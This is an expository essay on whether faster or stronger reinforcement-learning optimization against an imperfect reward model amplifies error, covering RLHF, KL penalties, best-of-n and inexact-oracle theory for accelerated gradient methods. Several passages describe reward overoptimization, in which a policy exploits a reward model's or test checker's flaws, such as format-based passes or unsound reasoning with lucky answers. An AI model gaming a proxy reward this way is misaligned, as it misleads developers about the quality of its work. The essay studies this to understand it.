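# Does faster or stronger optimization against an imperfect reward signal necessarily amplify error?

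## The question and the terms needed to state it

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many AI systems, including the large language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. The system produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers want faithful summaries or working code, but the reward usually measures something else, such as predicted human approval or the results of some tests. The *true reward* is the quantity the developers want maximized, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect signal that training maximizes.

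Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimization theory offers a more exact version of this warning. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that more aggressive methods accumulate the errors of an inexact signal more strongly, but it limits this claim to particular methods and models of error. "Faster" and "harder" training are different things, and "error" covers several quantities, so the claim does not by itself show that training a language model faster or harder on a flawed reward must leave it more misaligned.

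### Training on a reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible response, and it generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called a *policy*. Training starts from a *reference policy*, usually a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples.

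The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. In an early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better summary. The published dataset contains about 65,000 of these choices.

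The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To fit it, developers assume that the chance of a person preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

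Error already enters at this stage. In the summarization project, the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reward model fitted to such data inherits the disagreement, and it must also extrapolate to responses unlike any the labelers saw.

In the last step an algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that scored well. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in any one update. They did not maximize the bare score. Their full reward was

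$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the reference policy. It measures, in units called nats, how far one distribution has moved from another. A policy identical to the reference has a KL divergence of zero. One that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and doubles the probability of everything else has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually charge the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

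Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. Lambert also argues that the optimization needs restraint because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to the penalized problem, a policy that assigns each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ concentrates probability on high-scoring responses, and a large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged. The formula specifies the optimal policy for a given $\beta$, but not how many updates an algorithm needs to reach it.

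A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. *Best-of-n* selection draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the reference policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This divergence grows very slowly with $n$, from 0.19 nats at $n = 2$ to about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$.

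For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests on the code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It removes the need to estimate human preferences, and Liu and colleagues see the main difficulty as exploring a huge space of responses when passes may be rare. Passing is still a proxy for correctness, because a program can pass every test and be wrong on an untested input.

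### Gradients, steps and oracles

The theorems about accelerated methods come from a simpler setting. Suppose someone has to find the lowest point of a function, such as $f(x) = x^2$, without seeing its formula. They can only submit a value of $x$ and receive the function's height and slope at that point. Theorists call the source of these answers an *oracle*. The slope, or with many variables the list of slopes along every axis, is the *gradient*. It points uphill, so a gradient method moves in the opposite direction, by the gradient multiplied by a number called the *step size*.

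Increasing the step size speeds up gradient descent only to a point. Suppose the method is minimizing $x^2$ from $x = 10$, where the gradient is 20. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and gradually approaches zero. With a step size of 0.5, it reaches zero in one step. With a step size of 1, it moves to −10, then back to 10, and repeats this forever.

The example is easy because $x^2$ is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, proves that any local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so the method cannot settle at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Nobody has such a guarantee for the parameters of a large neural network.

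Suppose the oracle is faulty and returns $2x + 1$ as the gradient instead of $2x$. The method with step size 0.1 then converges to $x = -0.5$, where the reported slope is zero. An *inexact oracle* gives answers with an error of bounded size, which theorists write as $\delta$. Language model training is comparable because it also repeatedly queries a source whose answers are close to correct but not exact, though it maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a function.

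### Speed and strength

*Speed* of optimization is how much progress a method makes on the proxy per step or per unit of compute. Gasnikov and colleagues give the standard guarantees for smooth convex functions with an exact oracle. After $k$ steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/k$ for ordinary gradient descent and to $1/k^2$ for Nesterov's fast gradient method, published in 1983. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 1/100 and 1/10,000 after a hundred steps.

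*Strength* of optimization is how far the policy has moved in total, regardless of how fast it moved. KL divergence from the reference policy measures it, as does the number of candidates in best-of-n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same idea in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they treat a cap on the KL divergence as a limit on "optimization pressure". Picking the best of 1,000 responses is fairly strong optimization, but it has no speed in the gradient sense because the policy takes no steps.

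In PPO, how fast the policy changes is easy to confuse with how far it moves overall. Gao and colleagues observe that PPO's objective implicitly penalizes the distance between the new policy and a *recent* one, which controls the speed of change. The explicit KL penalty applies to the total distance from the *initial* policy. Limiting the size of each step also makes this total distance grow much more slowly, so an experimenter who changes either the speed or the distance usually changes both.

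In practice, a developer can speed up optimization with little effect on the level where performance flattens out, or can change that level too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Details such as how the loss is averaged and normalized, or the order of the training problems, mostly changed how efficiently a run used compute and had little effect on its final level of performance. Whole training recipes, however, did differ in that final level.

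KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in directions that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They trust KL divergence for comparing runs of the same method but advise against using it to compare different methods.

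### The proxy gap and the true-reward loss

Measuring harm requires access to the true reward, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled the comparisons on which they trained smaller proxy models, and it could then score any policy they produced. Later experiments, including those of Aouad and colleagues, use the same setup. Because the gold score stands in for human judgment, these experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

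The *proxy gap* is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward. The *true-reward loss* is the best attainable true reward minus the true reward obtained. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose both rewards are on the same scale, both are zero for the reference policy, and the best attainable true reward is 2.5.

| Point in training | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy gap | True-reward loss |
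|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Early | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Late | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

From early to middle, the proxy gap nearly doubles while the true-reward loss shrinks, so the policy improves even as the proxy becomes a worse guide to its quality. Further training does damage only between middle and late. This is *overoptimization*, the regime in which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Neither the proxy gap nor the proxy reward alone would have shown when this regime began, because the gap was already growing while the policy improved and the proxy reward kept rising throughout.

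Papers use these terms differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy gap" to mean the true reward minus the proxy reward of a single response, which has the opposite sign and involves no comparison with a starting point. Liu and colleagues measure the difference in true utility between the response that the reward model ranks highest and the best response available, which is close to the true-reward loss. They stress that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it has seen and still do badly by this measure, because optimization can concentrate on the responses that the model overrates.

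### Three questions in one

The title question matters more now than when RLHF was a short final stage of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a single 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Much of the reward also no longer comes from people. Wang and colleagues warn that when another language model acts as the judge, the reward reflects that model's blind spots and biases. A checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

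Whether faster or stronger optimization necessarily amplifies error is really three questions:

1. At a fixed number of steps, does a faster method leave more error?
2. At a fixed distance from the reference policy, does speed matter?
3. As the distance grows, must the true reward fall?

Theorems about gradient methods address the case where the number of steps is fixed. In these theorems, "error" means the shortfall from the optimum, which corresponds to the loss in true reward. Even if faster optimization amplified error in this case, that alone would not settle much about language models, because a faster method has usually moved further after the same number of steps, and the extra distance might account for all of the extra error.

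Holding the distance fixed removes that ambiguity. Suppose two policies are both 10 nats from the same reference policy, but one was reached in a few large updates and the other in many small ones. Very different policies can have the same KL divergence, so the definitions don't imply that these two have equal true reward, or that the slower one has more.

The question about growing distance does not involve speed, and it can be posed for best-of-n by letting $n$ increase. The question is whether the true reward must fall as distance grows. A measured curve that turns downward shows only that it can fall, and a single proxy whose optimization never lowers the true reward would be enough to show that it need not. Much may depend on the kind of error in the proxy. A policy can learn to exploit a checker that passes any answer written in a certain format, but it has nothing to exploit when a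 checker occasionally fails a correct answer by chance.

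## Why accelerated gradient methods accumulate errors and slow ones do not

Gasnikov and colleagues base their warning about aggressive methods on a theorem about convex functions. In *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle* (working paper 2011, journal version 2014), Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov studied problems in which computing each gradient requires solving a smaller optimization problem, which software can often solve only approximately. They proved that with ordinary gradient descent, the lasting effect of these errors on the final answer is at most the size of a single error. For Nesterov's fast gradient method, their bound on the effect grows with every step, and they proved that any equally fast method has the same defect.

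Here $f$ corresponds to the true reward with its sign reversed, and the oracle's answers correspond to the proxy. The method returns a point $y$, and all the bounds are on the shortfall $f(y) - f^*$, where $f^*$ is the lowest value of $f$. This shortfall corresponds to the true-reward loss.

### An oracle with bounded error

A function is *$L$-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $f$ is also convex, its tangent at any point $y$ lies on or below the graph, and at another point $x$ the graph is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|x-y\|^2$ above the tangent. Devolder and colleagues loosen this property by a fixed amount. For every query point $y$, a *$(\delta, L)$-oracle* returns a height $f_\delta(y)$ and a gradient $g_\delta(y)$ such that, for all $x$,

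$$0 \;\le\; f(x) - f_\delta(y) - \langle g_\delta(y),\, x-y\rangle \;\le\; \tfrac{L}{2}\|x-y\|^2 + \delta .$$

The angle brackets give the change in height that the reported gradient predicts between $y$ and $x$. The left inequality keeps the reported line from rising above the function, and the right one limits how far it can fall below. When $\delta = 0$, only the exact height and gradient satisfy both inequalities.

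Setting $x = y$ shows that the reported height is never too high and at most $\delta$ too low. But if the search has no constraints, the gradient error can be as large as $\sqrt{2\delta L}$. For $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, that is about 0.014, or 140 times $\delta$.

The faulty oracle from the previous section, which returned the slope $2x+1$ for the function $x^2$, is a $(\delta, L)$-oracle with $L = 4$ and $\delta = 1/2$ if it also returns every height 1/4 too low.

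Several ordinary kinds of error fit too. If the oracle computes its answer at a point near the one requested, $\delta$ is proportional to the squared distance between them. *Universal Intermediate Gradient Method for Convex Problems with Inexact Oracle* (Kamzolov, Dvurechensky and Gasnikov, 2019) shows that in a bounded search region of diameter $D$, if heights are off by at most $\delta_1$ and gradients by at most $\delta_2$, then $\delta = 2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 D$.

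### Gradient descent averages its errors

With an inexact oracle, gradient descent works as follows:

1. Query the oracle at $x_k$ and receive $g_k$.
2. Move to $x_{k+1} = x_k - g_k/L$.
3. After $k$ steps, return the average of $x_1, \dots, x_k$.

The method returns an average because a single step based on a wrong gradient can lead uphill. If $R$ is the distance from the starting point to a minimizer $x^*$, Devolder and colleagues prove that

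$$f(\text{average}) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{LR^2}{2k} + \delta .$$

The proof follows the squared distance to $x^*$. By the two inequalities in the definition, each step changes this squared distance by at most

$$-\frac{2}{L}\big(f(x_{k+1}) - f^* - \delta\big).$$

So whenever a step ends more than $\delta$ above the minimum, it also brings the method closer to $x^*$. The squared distance to $x^*$ starts at $R^2$ and cannot fall below zero, so the gaps above the minimum add up to at most $LR^2/2 + k\delta$ over $k$ steps. Dividing by $k$ gives the bound, because a convex function's value at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points. Each of the $k$ errors has weight $1/k$, so together they contribute at most $\delta$, however long the method runs.

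### The fast method gives new errors full weight

Gasnikov and colleagues explain the fast gradient method as a combination of two slow ones. One moves a point downhill, and the other builds up a model of the function from all the gradients received so far. Without constraints, iteration $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ has four steps:

1. Query the oracle at $x_k$ and receive $g_k$.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step, $y_k = x_k - g_k/L$.
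3. Combine all past gradients, with growing weights, into a second point, $z_k = x_0 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{i+1}{2}\, g_i$.
4. Make the next query between the two, at $x_{k+1} = \frac{k+1}{k+3}\, y_k + \frac{2}{k+3}\, z_k$.

The method returns $y_k$. The third step is where it reuses the past, and the weights there grow steadily: the first gradient has weight 1/2 and the hundredth has weight 50. The bound in the 2011 paper is

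$$f(y_k) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{4LR^2}{(k+1)(k+2)} + \frac{k+3}{3}\,\delta .$$

The first term shrinks like $1/k^2$, but the second grows without limit.

To see where the growing term comes from, let $A_k$ be the total weight of the gradients up to step $k$, which is $(k+1)(k+2)/4$. Each oracle answer supplies a straight line that lies below $f$. Add up these lines with their weights, add the penalty $\tfrac{L}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2$ for distance from the start, and call the lowest value of the resulting model $\psi_k$. With an exact oracle, the method maintains

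$$A_k f(y_k) \le \psi_k$$

at every step. Since the lines lie below $f$, evaluating the model at $x^*$ shows that $\psi_k$ is at most $A_k f^* + LR^2/2$. Dividing by $A_k$ then gives the $1/k^2$ rate. (This division yields the constant 2 where the 2011 paper has a looser 4. Devolder (2013), in *Exactness, Inexactness and Stochasticity in First-Order Methods for Large-Scale Convex Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, uses the smaller constant.)

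With an inexact oracle, the same argument needs the right-hand inequality of the definition at each step $i$ to limit how high $f(y_i)$ can be, and that inequality has an extra $\delta$ in it. The argument multiplies $f(y_i)$ by the whole accumulated weight $A_i$, so it multiplies the $\delta$ by $A_i$ as well. After $k$ steps,

$$A_k f(y_k) \;\le\; \psi_k + (A_0 + A_1 + \dots + A_k)\,\delta .$$

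Dividing by $A_k$ gives the error from step $i$ a weight of $A_i/A_k$. At $k = 100$, the newest error has weight 1, the error from step 50 has weight 0.26, and the error from step 10 has weight 0.01. Each error's weight starts at 1 and shrinks with later steps, but the weights add up to $(k+3)/3$, which is about 34 at $k = 100$. In gradient descent, the weights add up to 1 after any number of steps.

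### A numerical comparison

Take $L = R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. The two bounds on the shortfall are then:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Fast gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1001 | 0.0955 |
| 10 | 0.0501 | 0.0307 |
| 61 | 0.0083 | 0.0032 |
| 119 | 0.00430 | 0.00434 |
| 164 | 0.0031 | 0.0057 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0334 |

The fast method has the better bound from step 5 to step 118. Its bound is lowest near step 61, at about 0.0032, and gradient descent's bound drops below it at step 119. At 1,000 steps, the fast method's bound is more than fifty times as large as gradient descent's. The results are similar with the thesis's smaller constant: the fast method's bound is lowest at about step 48 (0.0025), and gradient descent's drops below it at step 121.

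Even for these methods, then, the question of whether a faster method leaves more error after a fixed number of steps has no single answer. Speed helps early on, while the distance still to cover dominates the bound, and it hurts later, when the oracle's errors dominate. A user of the fast method can also stop at its best point. Minimizing the bound puts this point near

$$k \approx 2\left(\frac{3LR^2}{\delta}\right)^{1/3} - 1,$$

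where the guaranteed shortfall is of order $(LR^2)^{1/3}\delta^{2/3}$. An oracle 1,000 times more accurate would move the stopping point about ten times further out and reduce the shortfall there about a hundredfold. Gradient descent needs 164 steps before its bound beats the best that the fast method could guarantee at step 61. After that, it can approach $\delta$ itself, which the fast method's bound never allows.

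A user can choose a good stopping point without knowing $L$, $R$ and $\delta$ by also querying the oracle at each $y_k$ and keeping the point with the lowest reported height. Reported heights are off by at most $\delta$, so that point is at most $\delta$ worse than the best one the run visited. This safeguard requires the error in the height to be small everywhere, which nobody can guarantee for a learned reward model.

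All of these numbers are worst-case bounds. They cover every convex function and every pattern of error that the definition allows, including errors an adversary might choose, and Devolder calls this kind of analysis "essentially adversarial". The bounds don't predict a typical run, and in practice the fast method might stay ahead long after step 119 or never fall behind.

The faulty oracle for $x^2$ shows how loose the bound can be. It adds 1 to the true slope at every step, and the slope it reports, $2x+1$, is the exact slope of another convex function, $x^2 + x$. The fast method therefore converges to the minimum of that function, at $x = -0.5$, just as gradient descent does. Its error on $x^2$ settles at 0.25 instead of accumulating, while the bound on that error keeps rising.

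### Why no equally fast method can avoid the problem

The growing term might have been a weakness of Nesterov's particular method, or of the proof. Devolder and colleagues rule this out. Suppose that some method which uses only heights and gradients guarantees, for every $(\delta, L)$-oracle,

$$f(x_k) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{C_1 L R^2}{k^p} + C_2\, k^q\, \delta ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Then $q \ge p - 1$.

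The proof uses functions with kinks, such as $|x|$, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Let $M$ be the most the slope of such a function can vary between two points, so $M = 2$ for $|x|$. Theorists already knew that no method of this type can guarantee a shortfall of smaller order than $MR/\sqrt{k}$ on all functions with kinks.

The first step is to treat a function with kinks as a smooth function with an inexact oracle. Suppose the oracle reports the exact height and a valid slope at $y$. At distance $t$ from $y$, the function can be at most $Mt$ above the reported line. For any positive $\delta$,

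$$Mt \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{4\delta}\,t^2 + \delta ,$$

because the right side minus the left side is a perfect square. The oracle therefore satisfies the definition with $L = M^2/(2\delta)$. It has not given a single wrong answer. Here $\delta$ only measures how badly a smooth curve fits the kink, and the mathematician doing the proof is free to choose it.

Putting this $L$ into the supposed guarantee gives

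$$\frac{C_1 M^2 R^2}{2\delta\, k^p} + C_2\, k^q\, \delta .$$

A larger $\delta$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With the best $\delta$, their sum is $\sqrt{2C_1C_2}\; MR\; k^{-(p-q)/2}$. If $p - q$ were greater than 1, the method would beat the $MR/\sqrt{k}$ limit on functions with kinks, which is impossible, so $q \ge p-1$.

A method as fast as Nesterov's has $p = 2$, so $q$ is at least 1 and the error term grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. To avoid this growth, a method needs $q = 0$, and then its rate can be no better than gradient descent's $1/k$.

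Devolder's thesis sharpens this by showing that, for each $k$, the product of the coefficients of $LR^2$ and $\delta$ is at least $1/(2(k+1))$. For gradient descent the coefficients are $1/(2k)$ and 1, so their product is almost exactly the minimum. For the fast method, with the thesis's constant, the product approaches 4/3 of the minimum as $k$ grows, so a better design could improve little on either method.

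The theorem limits what a method can guarantee across all problems. It does not show that errors accumulate forever on any single problem, because the proof uses a hardest function and a $\delta$ that both depend on the number of steps. Devolder also notes that the result depends on this definition of an inexact oracle, and that other definitions can give more optimistic or more pessimistic results. For instance, the error bound stops growing when the function has at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere, or when the gradient error is uniformly small on a bounded region.

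### Methods in between

Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov (2013), in *Intermediate gradient methods for smooth convex problems with inexact oracle*, constructed a family of methods that fills the gap between the slow method and the fast one. They changed two things in the fast method. The gradient from step $i$ now enters with an adjustable weight $\alpha_i$, which need not grow in proportion to $i$. And instead of returning the latest gradient step, which they call $w_k$, the method blends it with its previous output:

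$$y_k = \Big(1 - \frac{B_k}{A_k}\Big)\, y_{k-1} + \frac{B_k}{A_k}\, w_k .$$

As before, $A_k$ is the sum of the gradient weights so far. The new number $B_k$ sets how much the latest step counts. The guarantee becomes

$$f(y_k) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{LR^2}{2A_k} + \frac{B_0 + \dots + B_k}{A_k}\,\delta ,$$

so the error from step $i$ now enters with weight $B_i$, where the fast method had $A_i$. Setting $B_k = A_k$ recovers the fast method. Setting every $\alpha_i$ and $B_i$ to 1 gives a variant of gradient descent with the same slow rate and no accumulation. The user cannot simply combine large gradient weights with small error weights, because the proof requires $B_i$ to be at least $\alpha_i^2$.

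If $\alpha_i$ grows like $i^s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and $B_i = \alpha_i^2$, the error after $k$ steps is of order

$$\frac{LR^2}{k^{1+s}} + k^s\,\delta .$$

Each method in this family accumulates as little error as the theorem permits for its speed. With $L = R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, and ignoring constant factors, the fast method ($s = 1$) reaches its best guarantee of about 0.002 after about 20 steps. The method with $s = 1/2$ reaches about 0.001 in 100 steps, and the slow one ($s = 0$) needs 10,000 steps to get close to 0.0001.

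A second design starts with the growing weights of the fast method and switches to constant weights partway through. Devolder and colleagues calculated from their bounds how many steps each method needs when $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-9}$:

| Target shortfall | Gradient descent | Fast method | Switching method | Fast-type steps before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 669 | 669 | 669 (never switches) |
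| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | no guarantee | 20,100 | 198 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10,500,000 | no guarantee | 2,000,000 | 18 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 200,000,000 | no guarantee | 200,000,000 | 0 |

At a target of $10^{-6}$, only 1% of the steps in the run are fast-type, yet the run is about fifty times shorter than gradient descent's. At a target of $10^{-8}$, twice the oracle's error, the best switching plan uses no fast-type steps.

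They also ran the methods for 500 steps on a quadratic function of 1,000 variables, at three levels of error. With an exact oracle, the fast method easily did best. With errors, it was more sensitive to them than gradient descent, and a well-chosen intermediate method reached accuracies that the fast method could not, in far less time than gradient descent. This is a single artificial problem with a bounded search region and uniformly small gradient errors, a case where other theorems limit the fast method's loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the ordering of the methods than for unlimited growth in error.

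### Choosing a method

When the oracle's accuracy is fixed, the best choice of method depends on the shortfall $\varepsilon$ that the user will accept. If $\varepsilon$ is above the fast method's best guarantee, which is of order $(LR^2)^{1/3}\delta^{2/3}$, the fast method is best and needs about $\sqrt{LR^2/\varepsilon}$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is below that level but well above $\delta$, an intermediate method is best and needs about $LR^2\delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is close to $\delta$, only gradient descent or an equivalent method works. None of these methods guarantees a shortfall below $\delta$, so a user who needs one has to find a better oracle. Kamzolov and colleagues later built an intermediate method that adapts to the function's smoothness as it runs, so the user doesn't have to know $L$ in advance, but it has the same trade-off between speed and error accumulation.

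Sometimes a user can get more accurate answers, for example by running the software longer on the inner problem. To reach a shortfall $\varepsilon$, gradient descent needs many answers (about $LR^2/\varepsilon$), but an error of order $\varepsilon$ in each is acceptable. The fast method needs only about $\sqrt{LR^2/\varepsilon}$ answers, but the error in each has to be much smaller, of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}/(\sqrt{L}\,R)$. Which method takes less work overall depends on how steeply the work per answer rises with its accuracy.

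Take $L = R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, again without constant factors. Gradient descent needs 100 answers with $\delta = 0.01$, and the fast method needs 10 answers with $\delta = 0.001$. The total costs are:

| Price of one answer | Gradient descent | Fast method |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\delta^2$ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| $1/\delta$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ | 1,000 | 316 |

The fast and slow methods need the same total computation when halving the error in each gradient doubles the computation needed to produce it. If the increase is larger, the slow method needs less in total because it can use many rough gradients. If the increase is smaller, the fast method needs less, despite being more sensitive to error.

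This comparison assumes that money or computing time can reduce the error. Kamzolov and colleagues split $\delta$ into a part that the user can make as small as desired and a part that the user cannot control. Spending more on each answer reduces only the first part. A fast method still accumulates the second part, and if that part is large compared with the target, the user must again choose a method for a fixed $\delta$.

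## Errors that acceleration does not build up

The growth in the fast gradient method's error bound depends on the wide range of errors that the definition of a $(\delta, L)$-oracle allows. The errors can point in a different direction at every query, and the gradients the oracle returns need not belong to any single smooth function. The growth disappears under several stricter assumptions about the error or the function. One of these assumptions, that the oracle returns exact information about a fixed but slightly wrong function, is close to the usual situation in training on a reward model.

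### Gradient errors that stay small across a bounded region

Suppose the search stays inside a bounded convex region $Q$. In d'Aspremont (2008), in *Smooth Optimization with Approximate Gradient*, the reported gradient $g(x)$ has to satisfy

$$|\langle g(x) - \nabla f(x),\, y - z\rangle| \le \xi \quad \text{for all } x, y, z \text{ in } Q .$$

In other words, a reported gradient may misjudge the change in height between any two points of the region by at most $\xi$. The practical motive was a class of matrix problems in which an exact gradient requires a costly matrix exponential, while a few leading eigenvalues can give a good approximation. With ordinary distances, the guarantee for the fast method becomes

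$$f(y_k) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{2LR^2}{(k+1)(k+2)} + 3\xi ,$$

so the method keeps its $1/k^2$ rate and the error term does not grow.

To see why, let $a_k$ be the part of the bound that comes from oracle errors, and let $\tau_k = 2/(k+3)$. This is the weight of $z_k$, the point built from all past gradients, in the next query. The two definitions of error lead to different recursions:

$$\text{for a } (\delta, L)\text{-oracle:} \quad a_{k+1} = (1-\tau_k)\,a_k + \delta,$$

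$$\text{for a uniform gradient error:} \quad a_{k+1} = (1-\tau_k)\,a_k + \tau_k \cdot 3\xi .$$

In the second recursion, each new value is a weighted average of the old value and $3\xi$. The first value is below $3\xi$, so no later value can exceed $3\xi$. The first recursion produces the term $(k+3)\delta/3$ in the original bound, which grows with $k$.

The factor $\tau_k$ appears because the proof compares heights only across short displacements, each $\tau_k$ times the difference between two points of $Q$. (This requires a standard variant of the method that chooses $y_{k+1}$ from a correspondingly shrunken copy of $Q$.) Under the uniform condition, the error shrinks in proportion to the displacement, whereas a $(\delta, L)$-oracle may be off by the full $\delta$ however short the displacement is.

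Devolder and colleagues showed that any oracle satisfying the uniform condition is also a $(2\xi, L)$-oracle, provided each height it reports is too low by $\xi$. Both bounds therefore hold for such an oracle. With $L = R = 1$ and $\xi = 0.0001$, the growing bound is about 0.067 after 1,000 steps and d'Aspremont's is about 0.0003, so the growth in this case comes from the looser analysis rather than the method.

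The converse fails. Take $f(x) = \tfrac12 x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and suppose that at $x = 0$ the oracle reports a height of $-\delta/2$ and a slope of $\sqrt\delta$. The reported line touches the graph at $x = \sqrt\delta$ and lies below it everywhere else, and the answer satisfies the definition of a $(\delta, 2)$-oracle. But the true slope at $x = 0$ is 0, so the change in height across the interval, computed from the reported slope, is off by $2\sqrt\delta$. For $\delta = 0.0001$, this error is 0.02, or 200 times $\delta$.

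Meeting the uniform condition can therefore take more computation. Devolder and colleagues calculate that when each gradient comes from solving an inner problem, a target shortfall of $\varepsilon$ requires solving that problem to an accuracy of order $\varepsilon^2$ under the uniform condition. With a $(\delta, L)$-oracle, an accuracy of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ is enough.

The region also has to be bounded. If the error in the gradient has length at most $b$ and the region has diameter $D$, then $\xi$ can be as large as $bD$, which gives no guarantee when $D$ is infinite. Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2026), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Accelerated Methods With Inexact Oracle Under Absolute Error Bound*, do not require a bounded region and assume only that the error has length at most $b$. Their bounds for two families of accelerated methods again contain an accumulated error, which depends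 on $L$ and the step sizes but not on the distance to the optimum. They also prove a lower bound on the accumulation for a subclass of first-order methods. A user who can obtain more accurate gradients can keep the accelerated rate, and they derive the schedule of accuracies that requires the least work while keeping the accumulated error below the term that shrinks.

An error that is small *relative* to the true gradient does less harm, at least to gradient descent. If the reported gradient is $\nabla f + e$, one step of size $1/L$ lowers $f$ by at least

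$$\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2 - \|e\|^2}{2L} .$$

If the gradient error $e$ is never more than half as long as the true gradient, every step keeps at least three quarters of the decrease guaranteed with an exact gradient, and the error vanishes at the optimum. A flawed reward rarely meets this condition, because the proxy's gradient is usually nonzero at the true optimum, where the true gradient is zero.

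### Curvature puts a ceiling on the accumulated error

A function is *strongly convex* if it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For a constant $\mu > 0$, this means that its value at any point $x$ is at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|x-y\|^2$ above its tangent at any point $y$. The condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$ compares the steepest curvature with the shallowest.

For such functions, Devolder and colleagues analyze methods that restart at regular intervals. A low height now implies a short distance to the optimum, so each round of steps begins closer than the last. For gradient descent, a round of $2\kappa$ steps gives

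$$\text{new shortfall} \le \tfrac12\,(\text{old shortfall}) + \delta,$$

and repeated rounds bring the guarantee down to $2\delta$. For the fast method, a round of about $4\sqrt\kappa$ steps gives

$$\text{new shortfall} \le \tfrac14\,(\text{old shortfall}) + 4\sqrt\kappa\,\delta,$$

which settles at $\tfrac{16}{3}\sqrt\kappa\,\delta$. Errors still build up within each round of the fast method, but the restart discards the sum of old gradients, and the next round cuts whatever damage they did to a quarter.

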